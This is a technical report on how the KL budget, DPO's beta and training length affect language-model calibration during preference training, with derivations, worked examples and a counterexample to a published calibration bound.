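# How the KL budget, DPO's beta and training length affect calibration during preference training

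## Calibration and preference training: the background

Calibration is the agreement between the probability a language model gives its answers and how often those answers are right. Preference training teaches a model to produce the responses that people, or another model standing in for them, prefer. Models are often overconfident afterward, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy. How overconfident they become may depend on how far training moves the model from its starting point, how strongly the method limits that movement, and how long training lasts. Few researchers have measured these effects directly, so much of what follows about them relies on indirect measurements and derivation.

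### Confidence against accuracy

If a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with 80% confidence each and gets 65 right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 15 percentage points, so it is overconfident on this set. With good calibration, it would have gotten about 80 right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so no single answer could have revealed the overconfidence. Calibration is also distinct from skill. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model which gives 25% to each of four options on every question has no calibration error, even though it is right only a quarter of the time.

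Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated when, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct, whatever the value of p. A finite test set hardly ever contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort predictions into bins and compare averages within each bin. This gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

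$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here M is the number of bins, B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is the number of predictions in that set, and n is the total number of predictions. The term acc(B_m) is the share of that bin's predictions that are correct, and conf(B_m) is their average confidence. The table shows the calculation for an invented case with 200 answers and three equal-width bins. The top bin holds the 100 answers from the example above.

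| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 80 | 0.55 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Average confidence over all 200 answers is 65% and accuracy is 56%, a difference of 9 points. The extra point comes from the bottom bin, where the model is slightly underconfident and the formula ignores the sign of the gap. ECE alone therefore can't establish overconfidence, which also requires the average confidence and the accuracy, or a plot of one against the other.

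Papers compute ECE in different ways. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and counts only the model's top answer. Other papers count the probability of every option, which can make ECE much lower. For example, if a model overstates the probability of its top answer by 15 points on a four-option question, it understates the other three by 15 points in total. If each is understated by 5 points, the average gap across all four options is 7.5 points. Because of these differences, comparing ECE within one paper is safer than comparing it between papers.

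### Reading answer probabilities off a multiple-choice question

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. This makes a question with lettered options convenient. The researcher shows the model the question and the options, asks for a single letter, and reads off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the four figures fall short of one, and Xiao and colleagues renormalise them:

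$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{j'\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(j'\mid x)}$$

In this formula x is the prompt, j is one of the letters, and π_θ(j | x) is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to that letter. Suppose the raw probabilities are 0.06, 0.54, 0.12 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.75, gives 0.08, 0.72, 0.16 and 0.04, so the model's answer is B and its answer probability, or confidence, is 72%.

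Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model has to see the answer options before it chooses, because otherwise the probability of a correct answer is split among its paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". With lettered options, each answer is a single token, and their largest models were well calibrated. Free-form answers need another method, such as sampling many responses and grouping them by meaning.

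Answer probability is also distinct from the confidence a model states in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the rescaled stated confidence of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 was generally better calibrated than their answer probabilities. So a chatbot can have poorly calibrated answer probabilities and still state reasonable confidence.

### From pretraining to preference training

Models are first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the training loss favours calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain the intuition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly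 when no adjustment in a certain family would reduce its loss. They assume rather than prove that pretraining gets close to this point, but their experiments on pretrained models support the assumption.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses and learns to behave like an assistant. Preference training then uses comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic version, in which the SFT model generates two responses to a prompt and a person marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to these choices. They model the probability that a person prefers one response to another as a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses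 that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

During preference training, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and measure drift from it. The reference is usually the SFT model, but in one experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) it was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a finished instruction-following model. Such a reference may already have lost some calibration, and a run that stays close to it would not restore it. Pipelines have also grown longer. The Tülu 3 models, for example, go from SFT through direct preference optimization to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

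### Two training objectives

The KL divergence measures drift. For a prompt x it is the average, over responses y that the trained model generates, of the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives option B 60% and the other options 40% together, and training changes this to 90% and 10% without changing the proportions among the others, the drift on that question is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 nats. The log-ratios of the tokens add up over a response, so for long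 responses it matters whether a paper reports drift per token or per response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback sets the reward against this drift. Rafailov and colleagues give its objective, which amounts to maximising

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Bigl[R_\theta(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Bigr]$$

Here 𝒟 is the set of prompts, R_θ(x) is the average score that the reward model gives the trained model's responses to prompt x, and β is the KL coefficient, which weights the drift penalty. When β is 0.1, the penalty for ten nats of drift cancels one unit of reward. Developers usually subtract β(log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)) from the score of each sampled response and maximise the result with the PPO algorithm.

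Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training. It works on a fixed set of N preference pairs and minimises their average loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), β is DPO's own coefficient, and Δ_i is the preference margin of pair i. For a prompt x with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the margin is

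$$\Delta=\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]-\bigl[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference model. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so Δ is 0 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.31 when Δ reaches 10 nats.

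The DPO loss contains no KL term. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by solving the reward objective in closed form and substituting the solution into the model of human preferences, which leaves the objective's KL weight, β, in the loss. Because of this derivation, a large beta is usually understood to keep the model close to the reference and a small one to let it move away, as Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. Both formulas use the same letter, so in this report "KL coefficient" always means the weight in reinforcement learning and "beta" the coefficient in DPO.

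### Settings and outcomes

The person launching a run sets the KL coefficient or beta, the learning rate (which scales each update to the parameters) and the number of steps. Drift depends on all of these settings together and on the data. The DPO run in *Know When You're Wrong* used a beta of 0.05, a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and 1,600 steps with 16 preference pairs in each, which comes to 25,600 presentations of a pair. These numbers are not enough to calculate how many nats the model ended up from its reference, so the drift has to be measured.

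Developers can still limit drift. Some reinforcement learning runs use a controller that raises or lowers the KL coefficient during training, and a developer can also stop a run once drift reaches a chosen value. The KL budget is the amount of drift a run is allowed or actually uses. Any claim about causes has to separate settings, such as beta, from outcomes, such as drift. If halving beta makes calibration worse, the cause may be greater drift, in which case a longer run at the old beta might do the same damage. Or the lower beta may have changed which answers gained probability, even at equal drift. An experiment that reports only beta and ECE cannot distinguish between these explanations.

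### The GPT-4 result and the evidence since

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the question prominent. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, expected calibration error (ECE) rose roughly tenfold, from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI compared only these two points and withheld the details of its training method, so readers cannot tell from the result whether the change came from drift, the KL coefficient, the length of the run or the fine-tuning before it. A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had noticed in a quick side experiment that their own RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated.

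Later evidence takes three forms: curves over checkpoints, sweeps over a setting, and before-and-after comparisons.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and measuring ECE at several of them shows when calibration changes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, did this by epoch (one pass through the data) for LLaMA-7B. In almost all their instruction-tuning runs, a form of SFT, calibration worsened with longer training. Three epochs of RLHF afterwards did no significant further harm. The RLHF result deserves some caution because that run used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and also limited the damage in their instruction-tuning runs. More generally, it is hard to separate the effects of step count and drift using a single training curve, because the two usually change together.

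In a sweep, researchers train several models that differ in one setting. Guo and colleagues swept weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, in a 110-layer image classifier and found that calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the value that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes a setting for performance alone can therefore miss the value that is best for calibration. The natural equivalent in preference training is a sweep over beta or the KL coefficient. This supports a causal claim about the setting better than a single curve does, but explaining how the setting had its effect also requires measuring drift in each run.

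Before-and-after comparisons are easier, since they need only the finished models. *Just Ask for Calibration* reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities, and Xiao and colleagues found ECEs between 14% and 20% in a group of preference-trained models. *Know When You're Wrong* compares training methods using the same Qwen model and the same data. SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. However, its DPO pairs were unusual because the rejected response for two of the tasks was an empty string, rather than the kind of near-miss answer that human raters compare.

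The choice of "before" model also matters a great deal. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the Tülu 3 models stage by stage and found that SFT, which comes before preference training, raised the rate of confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16%. A comparison between the pretrained and final models would wrongly attribute that increase to preference training. The paper also reports that first-token probabilities became more concentrated at each stage. This sharpening is only a proxy for lost calibration, because a model whose accuracy rose as fast as its confidence would also sharpen but remain calibrated.

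## Why preference training sharpens answer probabilities

When the KL coefficient is small, the exact solution to the penalised reward objective favours popular responses far more heavily than people do, so a model's probabilities can sharpen even if nothing goes wrong in training. It is less certain that this also explains overconfidence on factual questions, because the solution describes only the responses that the reward scores.

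### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, the reward and the drift penalty (weighted by β) are both averages over the model's responses, so they fit under one average:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

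The last denominator does not generally sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

J(π) then equals β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula, so DPO ideally has the same optimum, with its own beta in place of the KL coefficient. We can therefore use β for either here.

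Because of the exponential, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. At β = 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's probability relative to another by e^10, about 22,000. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider β = 0.001, a value they describe as common. A reward gap of 0.1 then makes one response more than 10^43 times as likely as another that had the same reference probability. They argue that this concentration is the correct solution to the objective, not a failure of the optimiser.

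*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) suggests reading the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises exp(r) to the tenth power. This is like treating one piece of evidence as ten independent pieces, which would make a person overconfident too.

Without a KL penalty, a model that maximises reward always gives the highest-scoring response, even if only 51% of people prefer it to the alternative, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Some recent reinforcement learning methods omit the penalty to allow larger changes to the model, according to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

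Training aims for π*, but a real run may stop far from it. The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the best one. Practical algorithms also optimise approximations to the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. How close a run gets to π* depends partly on how long it lasts.

### Two responses and a 70% majority

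For any two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

At the optimum, the log-odds of the first response against the second equal the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The reward gap comes from human choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic model of preferences, the share of people who prefer the first response is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). If 70% prefer it, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847.

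Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equal probability. Its log-odds are then zero, so the optimal log-odds are 0.847/β. The table gives the first response's share of the pair's probability for this majority and two others.

| People who prefer the first response | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 56% | 66% | 88% |
| 70% | 70% | 72% | 94% | 99.98% |
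| 90% | 90% | 92% | 99.93% | over 99.9999% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the human proportion. Smaller values exaggerate the majority and larger ones shrink it. At β = 2, for example, a 70% majority becomes 60%. These results describe the optimum, and a DPO run with a beta of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 may not reach it.

Xiao, Li and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when the minority response nearly disappears. Their argument is mostly about the reference model, which can distort the result even at β = 1. If the reference gives the first response 80% of the pair's probability and 70% of people prefer it, the trained model's odds for that response are 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, or a probability of 90%. If the reference gives it only 20%, the same human preferences raise it to 37%, and the model still favours the response most people rejected.

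When they sampled two responses per prompt, the reference model, Llama-2-7B, tended to give one of them nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect response length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two responses of different lengths can have vastly different probabilities. That explanation does not apply to lettered answers, which are one token each.

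A smaller β also doesn't always sharpen the probabilities. In one example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model gives a response 87% of the pair's probability, but the other response's reward is 0.25 higher. By the formula, the first response's share is 80% at β = 0.5 and 56% at β = 0.15. The two responses are equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and at β = 0.1 the second has 65%. Lowering β therefore first evens out the two probabilities, then sharpens them in favor of the second response.

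Whether β = 1 is special also depends on the scale of the reward. Only r/β enters the optimum, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Reward models typically overfit their training comparisons, and Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that a β other than 1 may then correct the scale of the reward. For example, if a reward model tripled every gap between scores, β = 3 would reproduce the human proportions. Two reinforcement learning runs with the same KL coefficient can therefore have targets that are sharpened by very different amounts.

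The same paper reports indirect measurements from Llama-2-7B trained with a KL penalty. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, was 1.05 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 0.1, while drift was 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.1. The formula would lead one to expect changes in this direction, but the responses also became longer, and entropy cannot show whether a model is overconfident. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes a more direct measure of sharpening, the change in log-odds between a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response. This measure is closely related to DPO's preference margin and is also only a proxy for calibration.

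Matching human preferences is different from being calibrated. Xiao, Li and colleagues call for matching preferences only on prompts without a single correct answer, such as questions of taste. Suppose a large set of factual questions has two possible answers each, and that on each question 70% of raters prefer one answer, with the majority right 85% of the time. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimum at β = 0.9 would give the majority's answer a probability of 72%, which is underconfident by 13 points. At β = 0.3 it would give 94%, which is overconfident by 9 points. Sharpening would therefore improve calibration here until confidence reached 85%, and harm it only beyond that.

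### Rewards that favour likely answers

If two responses earn the same reward, the optimum preserves the ratio between their reference probabilities, whatever the value of β. This changes if the reward partly favours responses that the reference model already makes likely. In the pure case the reward is r(x, y) = a log π_ref(y | x), where a is a positive weight. Substituting this into the optimum gives

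$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a}{\beta}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

Raising probabilities to a power above one and renormalising is the same as lowering the temperature, the number that divides a model's logits before they become probabilities. The temperature here is β/(β + a). When a equals β, it is one half and the exponent is 2. For a question with four options, the result is:

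| Option | Reference probability | Squared | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.685 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.247 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.062 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |

Dividing each square by their sum, 0.365, gives the last column. The top option gains more than 18 percentage points with a drift of only about 0.10 nats. If β is halved and a stays the same, the exponent becomes 3, the top option reaches 80%, and the drift is about 0.24 nats.

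Sharpening does not change the ranking of the options, so accuracy stays the same. If the reference model is calibrated, it is right on half of the questions with these probabilities. After sharpening, the model is still right on half of them but has 68.5% confidence, so it is overconfident. In principle, applying a temperature of 2 after training would undo the sharpening exactly.

Real rewards also contain information about quality. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) models the reward as true usefulness, r_true, plus the reference model's log-probability weighted by a. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref^(1+a/β) × exp(r_true/β). If r_true is higher for correct answers, accuracy can rise along with confidence, so calibration could improve or worsen.

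*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compares training on a task reward with training on the base model's own log-probability as the reward. With no KL penalty, a model maximizes the log-probability reward by giving only the base model's most likely response. Training on this reward was highly unstable in 3-billion-parameter models. The experiment rewards log-probability deliberately, whereas in preference training any such reward would have to come from the data or the reward model.

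### Evidence for the bias in preference data

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the sharpening comes from the preference data. People tend to prefer familiar and predictable text, and the researchers call the resulting tilt in preference labels "typicality bias". Their best test uses HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response with the higher average log-probability per token under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

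When two responses were equally correct, raters often preferred the one the base model considered more probable. The estimated weight on log-probability was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log-probability to one above it raised a response's predicted chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered the estimates to between 0.46 and 0.49. Equally correct responses can still differ in quality, so raters may have rewarded clarity or relevance, and a base model may give clearer text a higher probability.

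In a broader check, the researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred response the higher probability. Across five base models, the figure ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of bias, because better responses may be more likely anyway, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

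These estimates need converting before they can be used to calculate the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response and the researchers fitted their weight to the average per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, this gives an exponent of 1.057, whereas putting 0.57 straight into the formula would wrongly give 6.7. For a one-token answer, the average and the total are the same, but no one estimated the weight from ratings of single-letter answers.

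The researchers measured typicality with a pretrained base model, but preference training usually penalises drift from an SFT model. If the reward favours text that is likely under the base model, the optimum is the SFT distribution multiplied by a power of the base distribution. This is a pure change of temperature only where the two distributions agree.

A similar bias can enter when AI models label the data. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), AI judges were significantly more likely to support a response that had a higher probability under the judge itself. Accounting for this removed 61% of the judges' apparent preference for models from their own family, although the paper does not establish whether likelihood caused their choices. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely shifted their taste as judges toward predictable writing.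 This is some evidence against the concern that sharpened models would become even more biased judges and sharpen the next generation further.

Reward models may also contribute to the sharpening, since developers usually build them from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared words associated with agency and communion. On positively framed prompts, Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher and Gemma 2 2B ranked communion words higher, and reward models built on the two families showed the same difference. This suggests that the reward retains some of the language model's log-probabilities, but the study tested values expressed in single words, not the correctness of answers.

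Collecting more preference data would not remove a bias that the raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward could preserve it. By contrast, the paper found that supervised fine-tuning left outputs too uniform or too varied depending on the model and dataset, with no built-in tendency toward either.

### From preference pairs to lettered answers

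The optimum and its effect on pairs are derived mathematically, and the preference for likely text has been measured in some datasets. It is a conjecture that these lead to overconfidence about options A to D.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues, who measured high calibration errors in preference-trained models, say that preference collapse generalises to response pairs outside the training data and then to multiple-choice questions, where models put most of their probability on one option whether or not it is correct. They present this as an observation and do not derive it.

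The training objective alone does not explain why answer probabilities sharpen, because it averages only over the training prompts. If those include no multiple-choice questions, a sufficiently flexible model could reach the optimum on every training prompt without changing its probabilities for the answer letters. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so training also affects prompts outside the training set, but the objective does not determine the size or direction of those changes.

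Even when the training data includes such questions, the optimum may not sharpen the probabilities of the answer letters. It sharpens the distribution over whole responses, and the probability of the letter "B" is the total for all responses that begin with it. Suppose the reference model gives 40% to a single response beginning with "A" and 20% to each of three differently worded responses beginning with "B", so that B has 60% in total. Squaring the four probabilities and renormalising gives the "A" response 57% and the three "B" responses 43% together. The distribution over responses is sharper, but the model's answer has changed from B to A and its confidence has fallen from 60% to 57%. The temperature result holds for letters if the model replies with the letter alone.

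## What a limit on drift guarantees about calibration

Limiting a model's drift from a well-calibrated reference model gives a guarantee about its average confidence. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) states a stronger theorem, that a model close to such a reference also keeps a low ECE, but this theorem is false. Even the weaker guarantee requires very low drift on the answers themselves, and preference training usually limits drift over whole responses to other prompts.

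### The theorem

For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the KL version of the theorem is

$$\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_1)-\mathrm{ECE}(\theta_2)\le\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[2\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\theta_1}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_2}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)}\right]$$

With θ₁ as the trained model and θ₂ as the reference, the theorem limits how much ECE can rise during training. If the drift is the same on every question, the rise is at most 0.089 at 0.001 nats, 0.28 at 0.01 nats and 1 at 0.125 nats. Since ECE never exceeds 1, the theorem rules out no increase at 0.125 nats or above. A drift of 0.125 nats is little more than half the drift in the earlier example, where an answer's probability rose from 60% to 90%.

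Wang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model that diverges little from a well-calibrated base model should be similarly well calibrated. In one of their experiments, ECE rose during DPO training.

### A counterexample

Suppose a large set of questions has two options, A and B, and each is right half the time. The reference model gives both options 50% on every question, so its confidence and accuracy are both 50% and its exact ECE is zero. Exact ECE uses no bins and groups only predictions with identical confidence.

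Suppose training raises the right option to 51% on every question. The drift is 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.50), or about 0.0002 nats, so by the theorem ECE should rise by no more than 0.04. But the model then picks the right option every time with a confidence of only 51%, so its exact ECE is 0.49.

Wang and colleagues compute ECE for an answer sampled from the model, whereas most papers use the most likely answer. The choice makes no difference here, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.49 whichever option the model samples. It samples the right option 51% of the time, with a confidence of 0.51 and an accuracy of one, and the wrong option 49% of the time, with a confidence of 0.49 and an accuracy of zero.

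In this example the model becomes underconfident because its accuracy rises sharply. ECE can also jump when no answer changes. Suppose a model has 75% confidence on every two-option question and is right on 75% of them. Training raises its confidence to 76% where it is right and lowers it to 74% where it is wrong, a KL divergence of less than 0.0003 nats. Accuracy is still 75%, and average confidence is 75.5%. But every answer at 76% confidence is now right and every answer at 74% is wrong, so exact ECE rises from zero to 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.74 = 0.365.

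*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses the 50/50 case to show that exact ECE is discontinuous. Even the smallest shift in confidence towards the right labels makes ECE jump from zero to almost one half. When many questions share the same confidence, the model's errors on them can cancel out, but a tiny difference in confidence splits the group and the errors no longer cancel.

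### Where the proof goes wrong

The mistake is in the first step of the proof in the paper's Appendix E. ECE averages over questions with the same confidence before taking the absolute gap, whereas the proof takes the absolute gap on each question and then averages. Wang and colleagues justify this by the tower rule, which allows computing an average in stages but not moving it outside an absolute value.

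The result is the average per-question gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. It is never smaller than ECE and can be much larger. In the 50/50 example it falls from 0.50 to 0.49, a change of 0.01, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.04.

The rest of Wang and colleagues' proof works, but it bounds only the change in the per-question gap. That gap changes by at most four times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(KL/2), so the per-question gap changes by at most 2√(2·KL).

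None of the assumptions made by Wang and colleagues excludes the counterexample, because their theorem covers any two models and any divergence in a broad family that includes KL. Their bound would hold if they also assumed that exact ECE is continuous at the reference model. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is true if and only if the model's ECE equals its average per-question gap. But if every question has one right answer, the only calibrated models that meet this condition are always certain and always right. The calibrated model with 75% confidence fails it, with an ECE of zero and an average per-question gap of 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375.

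### Measures that change smoothly

Binning helps somewhat. With ten equal-width bins, confidences of 74% and 76% fall into the same bin, and the ECE in the second example is only 0.005. With twenty bins, an edge at 75% separates them, and the ECE is back to 0.365.

Such jumps may be rare in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to a model's logits before grouping its predictions. The two were nearly identical for several image classifiers on three standard datasets. This suggests that jumps don't seriously distort published ECE figures, but the study didn't test language models, and its result gives no bound in terms of drift.

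Computing ECE without bins would not help. Błasiok and colleagues point out that a neural network probably gives a slightly different prediction for every input, in which case exact ECE greatly overstates how far the model is from calibration. They propose measuring that distance as the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. For the 51/49 model it is 0.01, because moving every prediction back to 50% would calibrate it. By the triangle inequality, this distance cannot change by more than the average change in the predictions.

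It is unclear how to compute the distance efficiently, so Błasiok and colleagues relate it to measures that are easier to compute. One is the smooth calibration error:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(p)\,(y-p)\bigr]$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer, and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise. The function w takes values between −1 and 1 and cannot change faster than p does. Without this limit on its rate of change, the formula would give exact ECE, because w could be −1 at 49% and +1 at 51%. With the limit, those two values can differ by at most 0.02, and the smooth calibration error of the 51/49 model is about 0.005. Kernel calibration error with a Laplace kernel also changes continuously, and Błasiok and colleagues recommend it for practical use.

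Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that smooth calibration error changes by at most twice the average change in the predictions. Combining this with Pinsker's inequality gives a valid replacement for the theorem: for a fixed answer to each question, smooth calibration error changes by at most the average of √(2·KL). This is half the limit that Wang and colleagues stated for ECE. At a KL of 0.0002 nats, the limit is 0.02.

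### What low drift protects

There is a simpler guarantee for average confidence. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any one answer can change by at most √(KL/2). This is a special case of a standard lemma, quoted in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025), about the average of any bounded quantity. Averaging over questions gives

$$\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\theta}-\overline{\mathrm{conf}}_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr|\le\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)}\right]$$

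where the bars denote average confidence over the test questions. With a drift of 0.02 nats on each question, average confidence can move by at most √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the chosen answers stay the same, so does accuracy. A reference model with 70% average confidence and 68% accuracy could then end up at most 12 points overconfident.

The limit on average confidence holds even if some answers change, but accuracy may then change too. Low drift restricts which answers can change, because a new answer has to become more probable than the old one. At 0.02 nats, no probability can move by more than 10 percentage points, so an answer that leads the runner-up by more than 20 points cannot be replaced. The 50/50 model's accuracy could change sharply because neither answer had a lead on any question.

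The table compares the limits when drift is equal on every question. The last column shows the highest possible confidence on a single question if the reference model's confidence is 60%.

| Drift on the answer | Stated limit on the rise in ECE (false) | Limit on the change in average confidence | Highest confidence from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.09 | 2.2 points | 62% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.28 | 7.1 points | 67% |
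| 0.02 nats | 0.40 | 10 points | 70% |
| 0.125 nats | 1.00 | 25 points | 83% |
| 0.5 nats | none | 50 points | over 99% |

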